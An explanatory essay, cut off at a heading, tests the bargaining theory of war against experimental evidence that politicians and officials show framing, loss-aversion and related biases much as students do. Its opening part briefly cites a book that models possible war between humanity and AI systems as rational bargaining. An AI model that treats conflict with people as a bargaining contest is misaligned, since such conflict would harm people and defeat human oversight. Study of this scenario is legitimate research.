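# Whether experienced political leaders share the biases of laboratory subjects, and whether capable AI agents would

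## The bargaining theory of war and the objection that leaders are not laboratory subjects

Scholars of international relations have long relied on rationalist theories of war, which explain war between actors who pursue consistent goals based on sensible beliefs. But psychologists and behavioral economists have found that people systematically depart from rational belief and choice, mostly in experiments on students or the general public. A "laboratory bias" is any systematic departure first shown in such experiments. If presidents, ministers and generals share these biases, some wars may begin in ways that rationalist theories leave out.

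Defenders of the theory reply that the people who decide on war are experienced politicians who beat many rivals to reach office, so undergraduates' mistakes in the laboratory are poor evidence about them. Researchers can test this by running the same experiments on members of a political elite, meaning people with real influence over public decisions, such as legislators, ministers, senior officials, diplomats and military officers. The question of bias now also arises for capable AI agents, because Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model of war to analyze conflict between people and AI systems and assumes that both sides act largely rationally.

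### War as a failed bargain

The standard model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which separates three explanations for why wars recur despite the losses they cause. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the losses. They may collect the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Or they may weigh the losses and risks properly and still end up fighting. Fearon took up only the last explanation and found most existing versions of it incomplete. Even if each government expected to gain more than it would lose, both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produced, because fighting uses up lives and money. A rationalist explanation has to identify what stopped them from agreeing.

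The argument has a simple formal version. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, for instance a territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, so that B keeps 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything, and B does so with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A the amount cA and B the amount cB, both measured against the value of the prize, so a war over something trivial has high costs in this sense even if few people die in it. For states that are neutral toward risk, war is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B prefers peace as long as 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer every division in the interval

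p − cA < x < p + cB

to a war. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, which is positive whenever war costs anything. The balance of power moves the range up or down without closing it, so a weak state should get a small share but should not need to be conquered.

Fearon illustrated the point with two players who can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both are better off with any agreed split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

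The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that one exists, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither side is risk-seeking, so each would take half the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize is divisible, or the states can make it so with payments and concessions on other matters. Fearon thought all three assumptions were mild. He doubted that many leaders had been risk-seeking in this sense, and named Hitler as a possible exception.

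### How the range disappears

Suppose war would cost each side 0.1. If both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, any division that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 is acceptable to both. But if A puts its chance at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A demands at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, while B concedes at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. No division satisfies both, although each government is acting sensibly on what it believes. In general, no deal exists when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined costs of war. Here the difference is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.2.

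Fearon considered three reasons why the two sides' military estimates might differ. Emotional commitments might distort leaders' judgment, for example by convincing them that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's. War is so complex that analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions. Or each side might know things that the other does not. Only the last reason is fully rational under the strict definition that Fearon adopted from the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that two rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs.

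Private information only partly explains war, because two governments that want to avoid a costly war have a reason to share what they know. But each also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. Its rival knows this and discounts what it hears. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "some blustering" was to be expected from St. Petersburg. Costly acts such as mobilizing troops are more convincing than words, but they work partly because they create a real risk of war. Private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it is the first of Fearon's two main causes of war.

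The second is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one of them would have an incentive to break it later. The usual case is a declining state facing a rising one, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Fearon allowed for indivisible prizes as a third explanation but found it less compelling, and Powell (2006) later argued that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem.

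Biased beliefs can close the bargaining range even when neither side has private information. Suppose both governments in the worked example read the same intelligence files, which support an estimate of 0.5 for A's chance of winning. If A's leader overrates A's chance by 0.15 and B's leader overrates B's by 0.1, their estimates of A's chance are again 0.65 and 0.4, and again no deal is possible. Pooling information would not help, because neither side has a secret to disclose. If both leaders overrate A by the same amount, the range moves but keeps its width, and if each underrates their own side, it widens. It narrows when each overrates their own side, but a deal is still possible if the costs of war are high enough. At costs of 0.2 each, A would accept 0.45 and B would concede up to 0.6.

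Historical cases seldom show clearly whether leaders disagreed because of private information or bias. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once, so the two estimates of victory added up to more than one. Fearon attributed much of the disagreement to private information. Japan had far better intelligence and knew the quality of its reformed army, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it. But he also cited the historian Ian Nish, who recorded that many Russians scorned the Japanese military. Nish suggested that Japanese secrecy may have fed this scorn, but it could equally have been prejudice, and the estimates alone can't show which. This is one reason scholars turn to experiments, where the researcher controls what each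 subject knows.

### The biases found in the laboratory

The modern catalogue of biases goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose 1979 prospect theory describes how people actually choose under risk. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than by the total they end up with. Two of the best-known biases follow from this.

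A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. A shopper who prefers mince labeled 80 percent lean to identical mince labeled 20 percent fat shows a similar effect. In the typical experiment on risk, people choose the safer option when the outcomes are described as gains and take the gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, someone who would pay $5 for a mug might refuse to sell it for less than $10 once they own it. The effect of loss aversion on bargaining is not obvious, because a concession and a defeat are both losses.

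The taste for gambles among losses, by contrast, conflicts directly with Fearon's assumption that leaders do not like to gamble. Suppose two governments agree that each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war and that war would cost each 0.1, but each regards the whole territory as already its own by right. Each then sees any division as a loss, and each further slice hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing a share s hurts by the square root of s. War brings an even chance of losing nothing or everything, which hurts by 0.5 on average, plus 0.1 in costs, for a total of 0.6. A government prefers a deal only if it loses less than 0.36 of the territory, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The two losses must add up to 1, but the governments together will accept no more than 0.72, so they fight even though they agree on each side's chance of winning.

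Political scientists have used this mechanism to interpret real decisions. *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, a survey of this research by Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, reports Janice Stein's account of the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel. In her account, Egypt's President Sadat took Egypt's earlier possession of the Sinai as his reference point and accepted more risk than he otherwise would have. This after-the-fact interpretation of one leader's decision shows how the mechanism might work outside the laboratory, but a rationalist could explain it differently.

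The sunk-cost effect, also called escalation of commitment, is continuing a course of action because of what one has already spent on it, as when someone sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. In the bargaining model, past costs should make no difference, since they are the same whether a state settles or fights on. A leader who counts them anyway will hold out for more than the future costs of fighting and the chances of winning justify.

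Overconfidence is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy warrants, or rating one's own chances too high. The vast majority of drivers, for example, think their skills are above average. Researchers compare certainty with results by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about seven times in ten. The worked example above depends on overconfidence, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that scholars have long treated it as a cause of failed bargains and war.

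Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes or wants. Football supporters do this when they watch a replay and conclude that the referee wronged their team. A leader who wants a war, or has promised victory, can form a high estimate of the chance of success in the same way, and new information will then correct that estimate less than it should.

Some research studies how people reason about other players rather than how they judge facts. Level-k reasoning measures how many steps of "what will the other player think" a person carries out. A driver who leaves early to miss the holiday traffic has taken one step, and a driver who leaves late because she expects everyone else to leave early has taken two. Standard game theory assumes that players follow this reasoning to the end, but most people in experiments stop well short. This matters for war because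 a threat or concession is useful only if the side making it foresees how the other side will interpret it.

### The elite objection

Almost everything in this catalogue was first found in people with no political power. The imbalance persists in the study of international politics. Kertzer and Tingley (2018), in *Political Psychology in International Relations*, examined how authors classified the manuscripts they submitted to the journal *International Studies Quarterly* from 2013 to the first week of 2017. Thirty percent of the submissions on political psychology used experiments, compared with 4 percent of all submissions, and over a third of the psychological work dealt with public opinion, elections or parties. Kertzer and Tingley recount that rationalists had long doubted whether artificial laboratory studies could reveal much about world politics.

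The most definite version of this doubt is an argument about who leaders are. Its defenders include the political scientists William Riker (1995) and Dale Copeland (2001). The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Political leaders have come through a long process of selection and have years of experience in their work.
2. Selection and experience remove the biases that experiments find in students.
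3. Findings on students therefore do not threaten rationalist theories of war.

The first step is largely true, though it covers less than it may seem to. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor's 2013 survey, *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, describes elites as people prepared and selected for their positions by schools, connections and performance on the job. Connections and the right school may bring someone to office without any test of judgment. Experience also varies. The survey compares the officials who handled North Korea's nuclear program early in George W. Bush's presidency with the more practiced team that dealt with it later, and argues that the later team was better at signaling resolve. This is a single case, and the survey claims only that experience explains the change more plausibly than rival explanations such as fatigue from the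 Iraq War.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step, which the 2013 survey supports. Hafner-Burton and colleagues reviewed experiments from psychology and economics and concluded that experienced decision makers are less averse to losses, use mental shortcuts better in complicated situations and weigh the future more consistently. They also found suggestive evidence that experienced decision makers are more skilled at strategic bargaining. In these respects, experienced elites are closer than students to the rational actor of the theory. However, the survey also found suggestive evidence that elites are more prone to overconfidence. This combination is awkward for the bargaining model because overconfidence widens the gap between the two sides' estimates of their chances of victory. A leader whom experience has made less averse to losses but more confident of winning could be harder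 to bargain with than a student.

Experience also seems to transfer poorly from one task to another. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite a study of world-class Go players, who beat novices easily at Go but only narrowly at a related game on the same board. A prime minister may have spent thirty years on budgets, party conferences and elections but faced no more than one or two decisions about war, so it is unclear which part of that career the second step can draw on.

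The conclusion also depends on a strong version of the second step, because leaders who are only somewhat less biased than students on average could still fail to reach a bargain. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and the correct estimate of the home side's chance of winning is 0.5. A home leader who puts that chance at 0.71 will demand at least 0.61, but a perfectly calibrated opponent will concede no more than 0.6. One biased government can prevent a bargain, so rationalists need whatever corrects the bias to work reliably on both sides, at least when the costs of war are low.

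### The behavioral revolution and the rationalist answer

The fullest reply to the elite objection appeared in 2017, in a special issue of *International Organization* on the "behavioral revolution", its editors' term for using experimental findings about preferences, beliefs and decision making to revise models of rational choice. Hafner-Burton and colleagues opened the issue with the Iraq War. They argued that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq, but officials under Bush held very different beliefs, including that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. Saddam Hussein did not take in repeated signals that the United States was ready to attack. If that reading is right, experienced people on both sides made the kinds of errors that laboratory findings predict, although such a bad outcome makes it easy to find bias in hindsight.

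The editors accepted that students may be poor stand-ins for leaders where the stakes of a real decision differ greatly from those in a laboratory, or where studies have shown that elites differ from other people. But they argued that if a theory is supposed to hold for any decision maker, a sample of students is a fair test of it, provided that the researcher assigns the experimental treatment at random. Rational choice theory usually claims this kind of generality, so a rationalist who exempts leaders has to state the limits of the theory and explain why certain psychological effects should not apply to leaders.

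This shifts the burden of proof but does not show that leaders are biased. The second step of the objection now needs its own evidence, and the natural way to get it is to run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people, as in the studies that Kertzer later gathered in a meta-analysis. The editors also warned of a weakness on their own side, because attempts to repeat well-known behavioral experiments had raised doubts about which findings were robust. A bias that does not reappear reliably among students gives no reason to doubt theories about presidents.

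The game theorist Robert Powell defended the rationalists in one of the issue's two concluding essays. As the editors summarize his argument, most rationalist models in international relations are models of states, and findings about individuals do not automatically apply to states. Behavioral scholars must either attribute the biases to the state directly or show how individuals' biases combine into a collective decision. This argument does not depend on leaders being wiser than students. Powell feared that the new work would widen the gap between deductively valid theory and empirical research. Stein, who wrote the other essay, was more hopeful, partly because this wave of psychology, unlike earlier ones, rested on experiments.

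Powell's defense could hold even if every minister failed every test for bias, as long as governments corrected the errors of the people in them. The editors wrote that procedures that force officials to gather information and argue with rival departments might make policy more rational than any of the individuals involved, though research on groupthink had shown that groups can also make a shared bias worse. The elite objection could not survive such test results, because it is a claim about the leaders themselves.

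## What it means for elites and the public to differ, and how often they do

Testing the elite objection requires comparing elites with ordinary people, and the two groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with bias. A minister may be more patient than her voters and favor free trade more than they do, yet fall for the same framing effect. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022) sets out the ways the groups can differ and counts how often experiments find the kind of difference the objection depends on.

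### Attitudes, traits and decision-making

An elite-public gap is any measured difference between political elites and ordinary people. Kertzer distinguished gaps in attitudes (political opinions, such as support for foreign aid), gaps in traits (stable characteristics, such as patience or tolerance of risk), and gaps in decision-making (how the two groups respond to the same change in circumstances).

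He expressed the distinction with an equation that is standard in the analysis of experiments:

Y = a + B1X + B2Z + B3XZ

Y is the choice or opinion that the researcher measures. X is the treatment, which the researcher assigns at random. It equals 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. Z is a characteristic on which elites and the public differ. In the simplest case it only marks which group a person belongs to, with 1 for elites and 0 for the public. The other terms then have the following meanings:

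- a is the average answer among members of the public who did not receive the treatment.
- B1 is the treatment effect in the public, meaning the average change in answers that the treatment causes.
- B2 is the gap between elites and the public when neither group receives the treatment.
- B3 is the difference between the two groups' treatment effects, so that the effect among elites is B1 + B3.

In an invented framing experiment, 30 percent of the public choose a gamble when the researcher describes the outcomes as gains (a = 30), and 60 percent choose it when she describes the same outcomes as losses (B1 = 30). Among elites, the figures are 45 and 75 percent. Elites are more willing to gamble under either description, a trait gap of 15 points (B2 = 15), but they are as biased as the public because the framing effect is 30 points in both groups (B3 = 0). In the bargaining model, such leaders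 would be more dangerous than the average citizen, because the loss frame sways them just as much and they are already more willing to gamble.

If the elite figures were 45 and 60 percent instead, B3 would be −15 and the framing effect among elites would be half as large as in the public. A result like this would fit the elite objection, although the strong form of the objection is correct only if elites show no framing effect.

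Z can also stand for a measured trait, such as a risk-tolerance score. If elites score d points higher than the public on average, the equation implies that the two groups' untreated answers differ by B2 × d and their treatment effects by B3 × d. A trait gap therefore changes the treatment effect only if the trait alters how people respond to the treatment. Politicians might be far more patient than students, but if patience doesn't affect how people respond to a loss frame, students are still a fair sample for studying framing.

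Overconfidence fits this scheme less neatly. Researchers usually measure it without varying a treatment, so a difference in overconfidence between elites and the public looks like a difference in traits even though it is a difference in bias.

### What 162 comparisons found

Kertzer collected paired experiments to see how often elites and the public differ in their decision-making. In each pair, researchers ran the same randomized experiment on an elite sample and on a student or public sample. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He found 26 studies with 48 paired experiments, which gave him 162 treatment effects to compare.

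The effects differed significantly in 39 of the 162 cases (24 percent). At the usual 5 percent threshold, however, about eight of the 162 would look significant even if elites and the public never truly differed. Kertzer therefore corrected for the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of such false alarms among the results declared significant. After this correction, the size of the effect differed in 19 cases (11.7 percent). The effects differed in sign in only three cases (1.9 percent), meaning that the treatment moved elites in one direction and the public in the other.

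Gaps were larger in experiments on political representation, which concern how politicians and voters relate. One possible reason is that politicians misjudge voters. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 to compare 13,687 ordinary Americans with 4,852 people from the foreign policy elite. The elites systematically thought the public more isolationist than it was. In a paired experiment, elites also underestimated how strongly the public responds to cues from international organizations. Kertzer and colleagues attributed the errors mostly to stereotypes about the public and less to elites projecting their own views onto it.

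Steven Rosenzweig's work on political violence may be a similar case. He found that members of the public expected voters to reject candidates who support violence, whereas politicians, if anything, thought violence might help. The two groups could have reasoned equally well or badly from different beliefs about the electorate.

Even a real gap in decision-making may have nothing to do with bias. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, report that American foreign policy elites respond more strongly than the public to multilateral approval of the use of force. But giving such approval more weight does not necessarily make a person more or less rational. Kertzer's count combines many treatments of this kind with tests for recognized biases, so his 11.7 percent is an average over questions that differ greatly in their relevance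 to theories of war.

### How much of the attitude gap comes from who the elites are

Elites and the public also disagree about foreign policy in ordinary surveys. Elites tend to be older and better educated than the public, and a larger share of them are men. Observers can easily mistake the effects of these compositional differences, meaning differences in the makeup of the two groups, for effects of expertise.

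As another invented example, suppose that 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other people support a trade agreement, among both elites and the public. If 95 percent of elites but only 35 percent of the public are graduates, support will be 68.5 percent among elites and 50.5 percent among the public. This 18-point gap is due entirely to the difference in education, though a researcher could mistake it for an effect of expert knowledge. It disappears if the public sample is reweighted so that 95 percent of it are graduates.

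Kertzer made this kind of adjustment to American data from twelve survey waves between 1975 and 2018, in which 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered 1,504 matched questions. The raw correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986. He concluded that many of the gaps in attitudes came from differences in the groups' demographic makeup rather than from expertise.

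The correlations show how far the same policies are popular in both groups. Elites could be 20 points more favorable to every policy without lowering the correlation, so the correlations do not give the exact share of the gap that is compositional.

The adjustment helps establish whether expertise causes a gap, but for theories of war the unadjusted comparison is often more relevant. Leaders are older and more educated than their citizens, and if education reduced some bias, leaders would have less of it even if expertise had no effect. A defender of the elite objection could add that political careers select for education, so adjusting for it removes part of the process that is supposed to make leaders different.

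Evidence from outside foreign policy also suggests that elites and the public hold similar views. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022), the political scientists Eric Guntermann and Gabriel Lenz looked at participants in Kertzer's paired experiments who had not received a treatment. They report a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public, without adjusting for demographics. There were exceptions, and they mention an experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which the two groups made very different decisions about a foreign crisis. The correlation may also somewhat overstate the similarity, because the experiments asked about many different things, and a question to which nearly everyone says yes will produce high figures in both groups.

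Older research on political tolerance found elites more tolerant than the public on most issues, and scholars credited this to socialization in politics. *Elitism versus Populism* reports more recent American experiments that found little difference in undemocratic attitudes between politicians and the public. Local elected officials seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing bans on their political rivals.

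### How few of the treatments moved anyone

Guntermann and Lenz focused most of their replication on the 162 treatment effects. They first read every study and removed 23 effects that they thought did not belong in the comparison, because the treatment was a placebo, the outcome was not political, or the outcome only checked that the treatment had worked. In one study, for example, participants read newspaper op-eds, and 12 of the 16 effects concerned issues that their op-ed had not discussed. The original researchers expected no change on these issues, so the similar results for elites and the public are not evidence that the two groups respond alike to a real argument.

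This left 139 effects. Pooling closely similar effects from the same study then reduced the number to 90 and made the remaining estimates more precise. The table below gives the share of effects that differed between elites and the public after correction for false discoveries. The rows below the third use the pooled effects.

| Set of effects | Number of effects | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|
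| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| Without placebos and similar cases | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| After pooling | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Without well-established biases | 66 | 20 (30%) |
| Public significantly moved | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Elites significantly moved | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| Elites took part in person | 52 | 10 (19%) |
| More than 50 elites | 69 | 18 (26%) |

Guntermann and Lenz judged that Kertzer's main claim still held. Most effects still did not differ between elites and the public, and the precision-weighted average gap barely changed. But the share of significant gaps doubled, mostly because of the pooling. The average stayed low partly because a few very precise studies with gaps near zero dominated it.

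The replication's more troubling finding was that few treatments had any detectable effect. The public responded significantly to only 28 and elites to only 30. The replication gives the total number of effects as 139 in its text and 162 in its conclusion, but the figure reporting these results uses the 90 pooled effects. On that base, the public responded significantly 31 percent of the time and elites 33 percent. In most of the remaining comparisons, neither group responded measurably to the treatment, and their responses did not measurably differ.

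Some of these treatments may be weak, and participants may not have paid attention to others. Researchers can find out with a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants took in the information in the treatment. Only 13 of the effects came with such a check, and six of those 13 differed between the groups.

When the public did respond, 43 percent of the effects differed between elites and the public. That figure probably overstates how often the two groups differ. In a small sample, a result has to be large to be significant, so selecting significant results also selects those inflated by chance. An inflated estimate for one group then produces a gap with the other even if the true effects are equal. The problem is worse for the 63 percent figure, which depends on the elites' results, because elite samples are usually smaller. Guntermann and Lenz themselves thought they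 had too few effects to draw strong conclusions. Kertzer's 11.7 percent is probably too low, because it includes many comparisons that had little chance of finding a gap.

The row on well-established biases matters more for the elite objection, which depends on elites and the public differing on those biases. Guntermann and Lenz expected small gaps in experiments on biases that earlier research had already found in both groups, so they removed these experiments and looked at the rest. Of the remaining 66 effects, 27 (41 percent) differed between elites and the public before the correction for false discoveries. By subtraction, only five of the 24 effects on established biases (21 percent) did. But 24 effects from a handful of studies is a small sample, and it covers only biases that researchers have tested on politicians.

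These percentages don't show which group responded more strongly, because the replication measured the absolute size of each gap. A study in which politicians were more prone to a bias than the public counts the same as one in which they were less prone. The objection depends on elites being less prone, but at least one study in the set, by Sheffer and colleagues, found that politicians can be more prone to some errors than other citizens.

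### Why a missing gap does not prove sameness

Suppose experience halves the framing effect, as in the second version of the invented example, so that the loss frame raises gambling by 30 points in the public and by 15 among politicians. A researcher tests 1,000 members of the public and 100 politicians, showing each frame to half of each group. With only 50 politicians per frame, the measured difference between the two framing effects has a 95 percent margin of error of about 20 points either way, larger than the true difference of 15. The study would find a significant gap only about three times in ten, and the rest of the time a careless reader would conclude that politicians are just as biased as everyone else.

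A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Adding more members of the public would hardly raise it here, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the politicians. The researcher would need roughly 500 politicians to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, and a parliament with 120 seats could not supply that many even if every member took part. Low power is common in political science. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate by Arel-Bundock and colleagues that puts the field's average power at 11 percent.

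To show that two groups are alike, a researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then estimate the difference precisely enough to rule out anything larger. A nonsignificant result alone can't do this. In the example, even if the study measured equal framing effects in both groups, politicians could still be much less or much more biased than the public.

A more direct test of the elite objection is to measure the bias in elites alone. If framing moves politicians by 15 points and the public by 30, the two groups differ, but the politicians are still biased. A clear effect in an elite sample therefore counts against the strong form of the objection, whether or not the public shows a larger one. Finding no gap counts against it only if the treatment clearly moved the public and the estimate of the gap is precise enough. Kertzer's overall figure is good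 evidence against the assumption that elites and the public usually respond differently. It is weaker evidence about whether elites are biased, because answering that requires looking at the experiments on each bias.

### Who takes part in elite experiments

Small samples are hard to avoid because there are few politicians and most are busy. Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, found response rates ranging from 10 percent in some mail and online surveys of American legislators to 90 percent in a few studies of members of parliament. Secretaries and other gatekeepers often make politicians hard to reach, and researchers may have to make contact up to nine times to get an appointment. Heidi Hardt spent six months meeting 120 NATO officials and military representatives one by one to run a five-minute experiment on paper.

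Dietrich and colleagues point out that a small sample may also have too few participants to test several treatments at once or to compare subgroups. In Haley Swedlund's survey of aid officials in Africa, the samples were too small to compare aid agencies. To get officials to take part, she had also promised not to identify the agencies.

Willingness to take part also depends on the kind of politician. Vis and Stolwijk analyzed 342 elite surveys from eight large projects between 1987 and 2017. After controlling for country, survey method and other differences, they found that response rates were 16 percentage points higher for local and regional politicians than for members of the European Parliament, and 18 points higher for candidates to national parliaments. The politicians who are easiest to recruit therefore often have no say over war.

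A low response rate need not distort the results if those who refuse resemble those who agree. In one comparison of mail and internet surveys of American state legislators, the mail survey had about three times the response rate, but both samples were representative. However, researchers can check this resemblance only for characteristics they know about everyone, such as party or sex. They do not know how the legislators who refused would have responded to a loss frame, and the more careful thinkers may be the ones who decline to answer hypothetical questions.

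Experts whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted warned that staff sometimes complete online surveys for politicians, so a study of politicians' biases may measure an aide's instead. They recommended a final question asking who had filled in the form. The replication of Kertzer's analysis gives some reassurance, because gaps between elites and the public were about as common when elites took part in person (19 percent) as in the whole pooled set (23 percent).

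The choices in these experiments also seldom have consequences. Many of the experiments pay nothing for good decisions, and some officials may not accept payment at all. Linde and Vis got around this in an experiment with politicians by paying a charity that each participant chose. But the stakes of a few euros for charity are much lower than those of a war. A rationalist can say that leaders would think harder if lives depended on the answer, and a psychologist can reply that fear and time pressure might make them think worse. Low-stakes experiments cannot settle this disagreement.

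Participants also answer without the advisers and procedures they have at work, so an experiment would miss the effect of these on their decisions. *The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025) found that legislators largely resembled the public in their knowledge and learning, and were no better at reasoning. But by the time they voted on bills, their decisions appeared to rest on accurate beliefs about policy, which the paper attributed to legislative institutions.

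Dietrich and colleagues nevertheless think elite experiments are worth the trouble because, in their view, elites behave "fundamentally differently" from other people. Their case rests partly on the earlier survey evidence that experience reduces loss aversion, and partly on the positions elites hold. An ambassador, for example, has instructions from home, and a politician in a democracy has to be reelected. These differences in position would explain why leaders decide differently without showing that they are less biased.

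They also warn against the easier alternative of asking ordinary people to imagine that they are leaders, which does not give them a leader's experience. In an experiment by Renshon and Kertzer, taking on this role made hawkish participants more hawkish and dovish ones more dovish.

This research includes almost no presidents or prime ministers. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers can usually serve as proxies for them. These people shape foreign policy, and results on them bear much more directly on the question than results on students. But a defender of the elite objection could argue that competition for office is harshest at the very top, so a head of government has gone through selection that a cabinet member has not. Experiments on proxies cannot rule this out, though nobody has comparable evidence for it either.

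## Framing, loss aversion and sunk costs in politicians and officials

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave incumbent politicians and representative samples of citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same four kinds of choice. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone as citizens to the usual errors. Their evidence is strong for framing and status quo bias, but weaker for sunk costs and patience.

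### The disease problem

Sheffer and colleagues measured framing with the best-known task in the field, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A government has to choose between two programs to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 people. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read this version. The other half read that 400 people will die under program A, and that program B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will.

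The two versions describe the same programs, and both programs save 200 people on average. People can choose A if they dislike risk or B if they like it, but their choice shouldn't change just because "200 saved" has become "400 dead". Each participant sees only one version, so the task can show bias as a difference between the two halves of the sample but can't identify a biased individual.

Sheffer and colleagues give the full results in their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. Of the 154 politicians, 41 percent chose the gamble in the gain frame and 80 percent in the loss frame, a framing effect of 39 points. Of the 1,557 citizens, 36 percent gambled in the gain frame and 71 percent in the loss frame, an effect of 35 points. The margins of error put the politicians' effect between about 25 and 53 points. This range rules out two results that would have supported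 the elite objection, a framing effect of zero and one half as large as the citizens'.

The result also bears on Fearon's assumption that leaders are not risk-seeking. Four in five legislators preferred the gamble to a certain loss that was no worse on average. They were choosing between hypothetical health programs, so this doesn't prove that they would take military gambles, but it does mean that selection for office had not removed the preference for gambling when faced with losses. Sheffer and colleagues also estimated that 63 percent of politicians and 54 percent of citizens would gamble overall. The margins of error overlap, and the difference is in the groups' willingness to take risks, which is a trait rather than a bias.

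The experiment had a second treatment, which varied how responsible the participants should feel. Some politicians read that their own country was preparing for the outbreak and that they sat on the health committee that would vote on the programs. Others were asked to imagine that Germany was preparing for it, with no mention of a committee (Sheffer and Loewen 2019, *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*). Responsibility had no consistent effect on risk-taking. Belgian politicians gambled less when they were on the imaginary committee (45 percent against 65), while Canadian politicians gambled more (68 percent against 52), and neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level. Real accountability to voters or colleagues might have a larger effect than a sentence about a committee.

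### Lotteries for money

Studies in the Netherlands found politicians somewhat less biased than students. The studies measured the reflection effect, which is related to framing but involves different outcomes rather than different descriptions of the same outcome. In a typical task, some people choose between a certain gain and a gamble for a larger gain, while others choose between a certain loss and a gamble that risks a larger loss. Most people take the certain gain but gamble to avoid the certain loss.

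The standard of rationality in these studies is expected utility theory, which holds that people should weight each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The theory requires that preferences not depend on how someone describes the options, so a framing effect clearly violates it. The reflection effect is less clearly an error, because winning and losing money are different outcomes, but it is hard to reconcile with caring only about total wealth.

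Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament lotteries with real payments as well as hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. According to Vis and Stolwijk's summary in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, the members of parliament showed the reflection effect like everyone else but were less prone to probability weighting, the habit of giving very small chances too much weight and very large chances too little. For example, someone might pay much more than a lottery ticket is worth because a one-in-a-million chance feels larger than it is.

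Linde and Vis also looked at what politicians count as a loss. A reform may advance a party's policy goals but lose it votes, so whether it counts as a loss depends on which of the two a politician measures by. They found that votes seemed to matter more than policy for the politicians' reference point. A researcher who frames a task in terms of policy may therefore miss the loss that politicians care about, which could partly explain a small measured effect.

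Vis and Stolwijk report a similar result from their experiment with 211 elected local politicians from the larger Dutch municipalities and 260 students. When the task involved losses instead of gains, the share who preferred the gamble rose by 33 percentage points among the students and by 17 among the politicians. The politicians gambled more than the students when the task involved gains and less when it involved losses.

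*How politicians make decisions under risk*, an experiment with political choice problems, found much the same thing. Its politicians violated expected utility theory, but they were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses than the students. The experiment tested framing, loss aversion and the common ratio effect, a reversal of preference that often occurs when all the chances in a choice fall by the same factor. For example, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000.

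Direct measures of loss aversion are otherwise scarce in this research. Measuring it requires setting a gain against a loss, for instance by offering people an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 and counting how many refuse. The disease problem does not do this, because each of its versions contains only gains or only losses. There is therefore still little evidence from politicians themselves to support the finding by Hafner-Burton and colleagues that experienced decision makers are less averse to losses.

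### Intelligence agents and intuition

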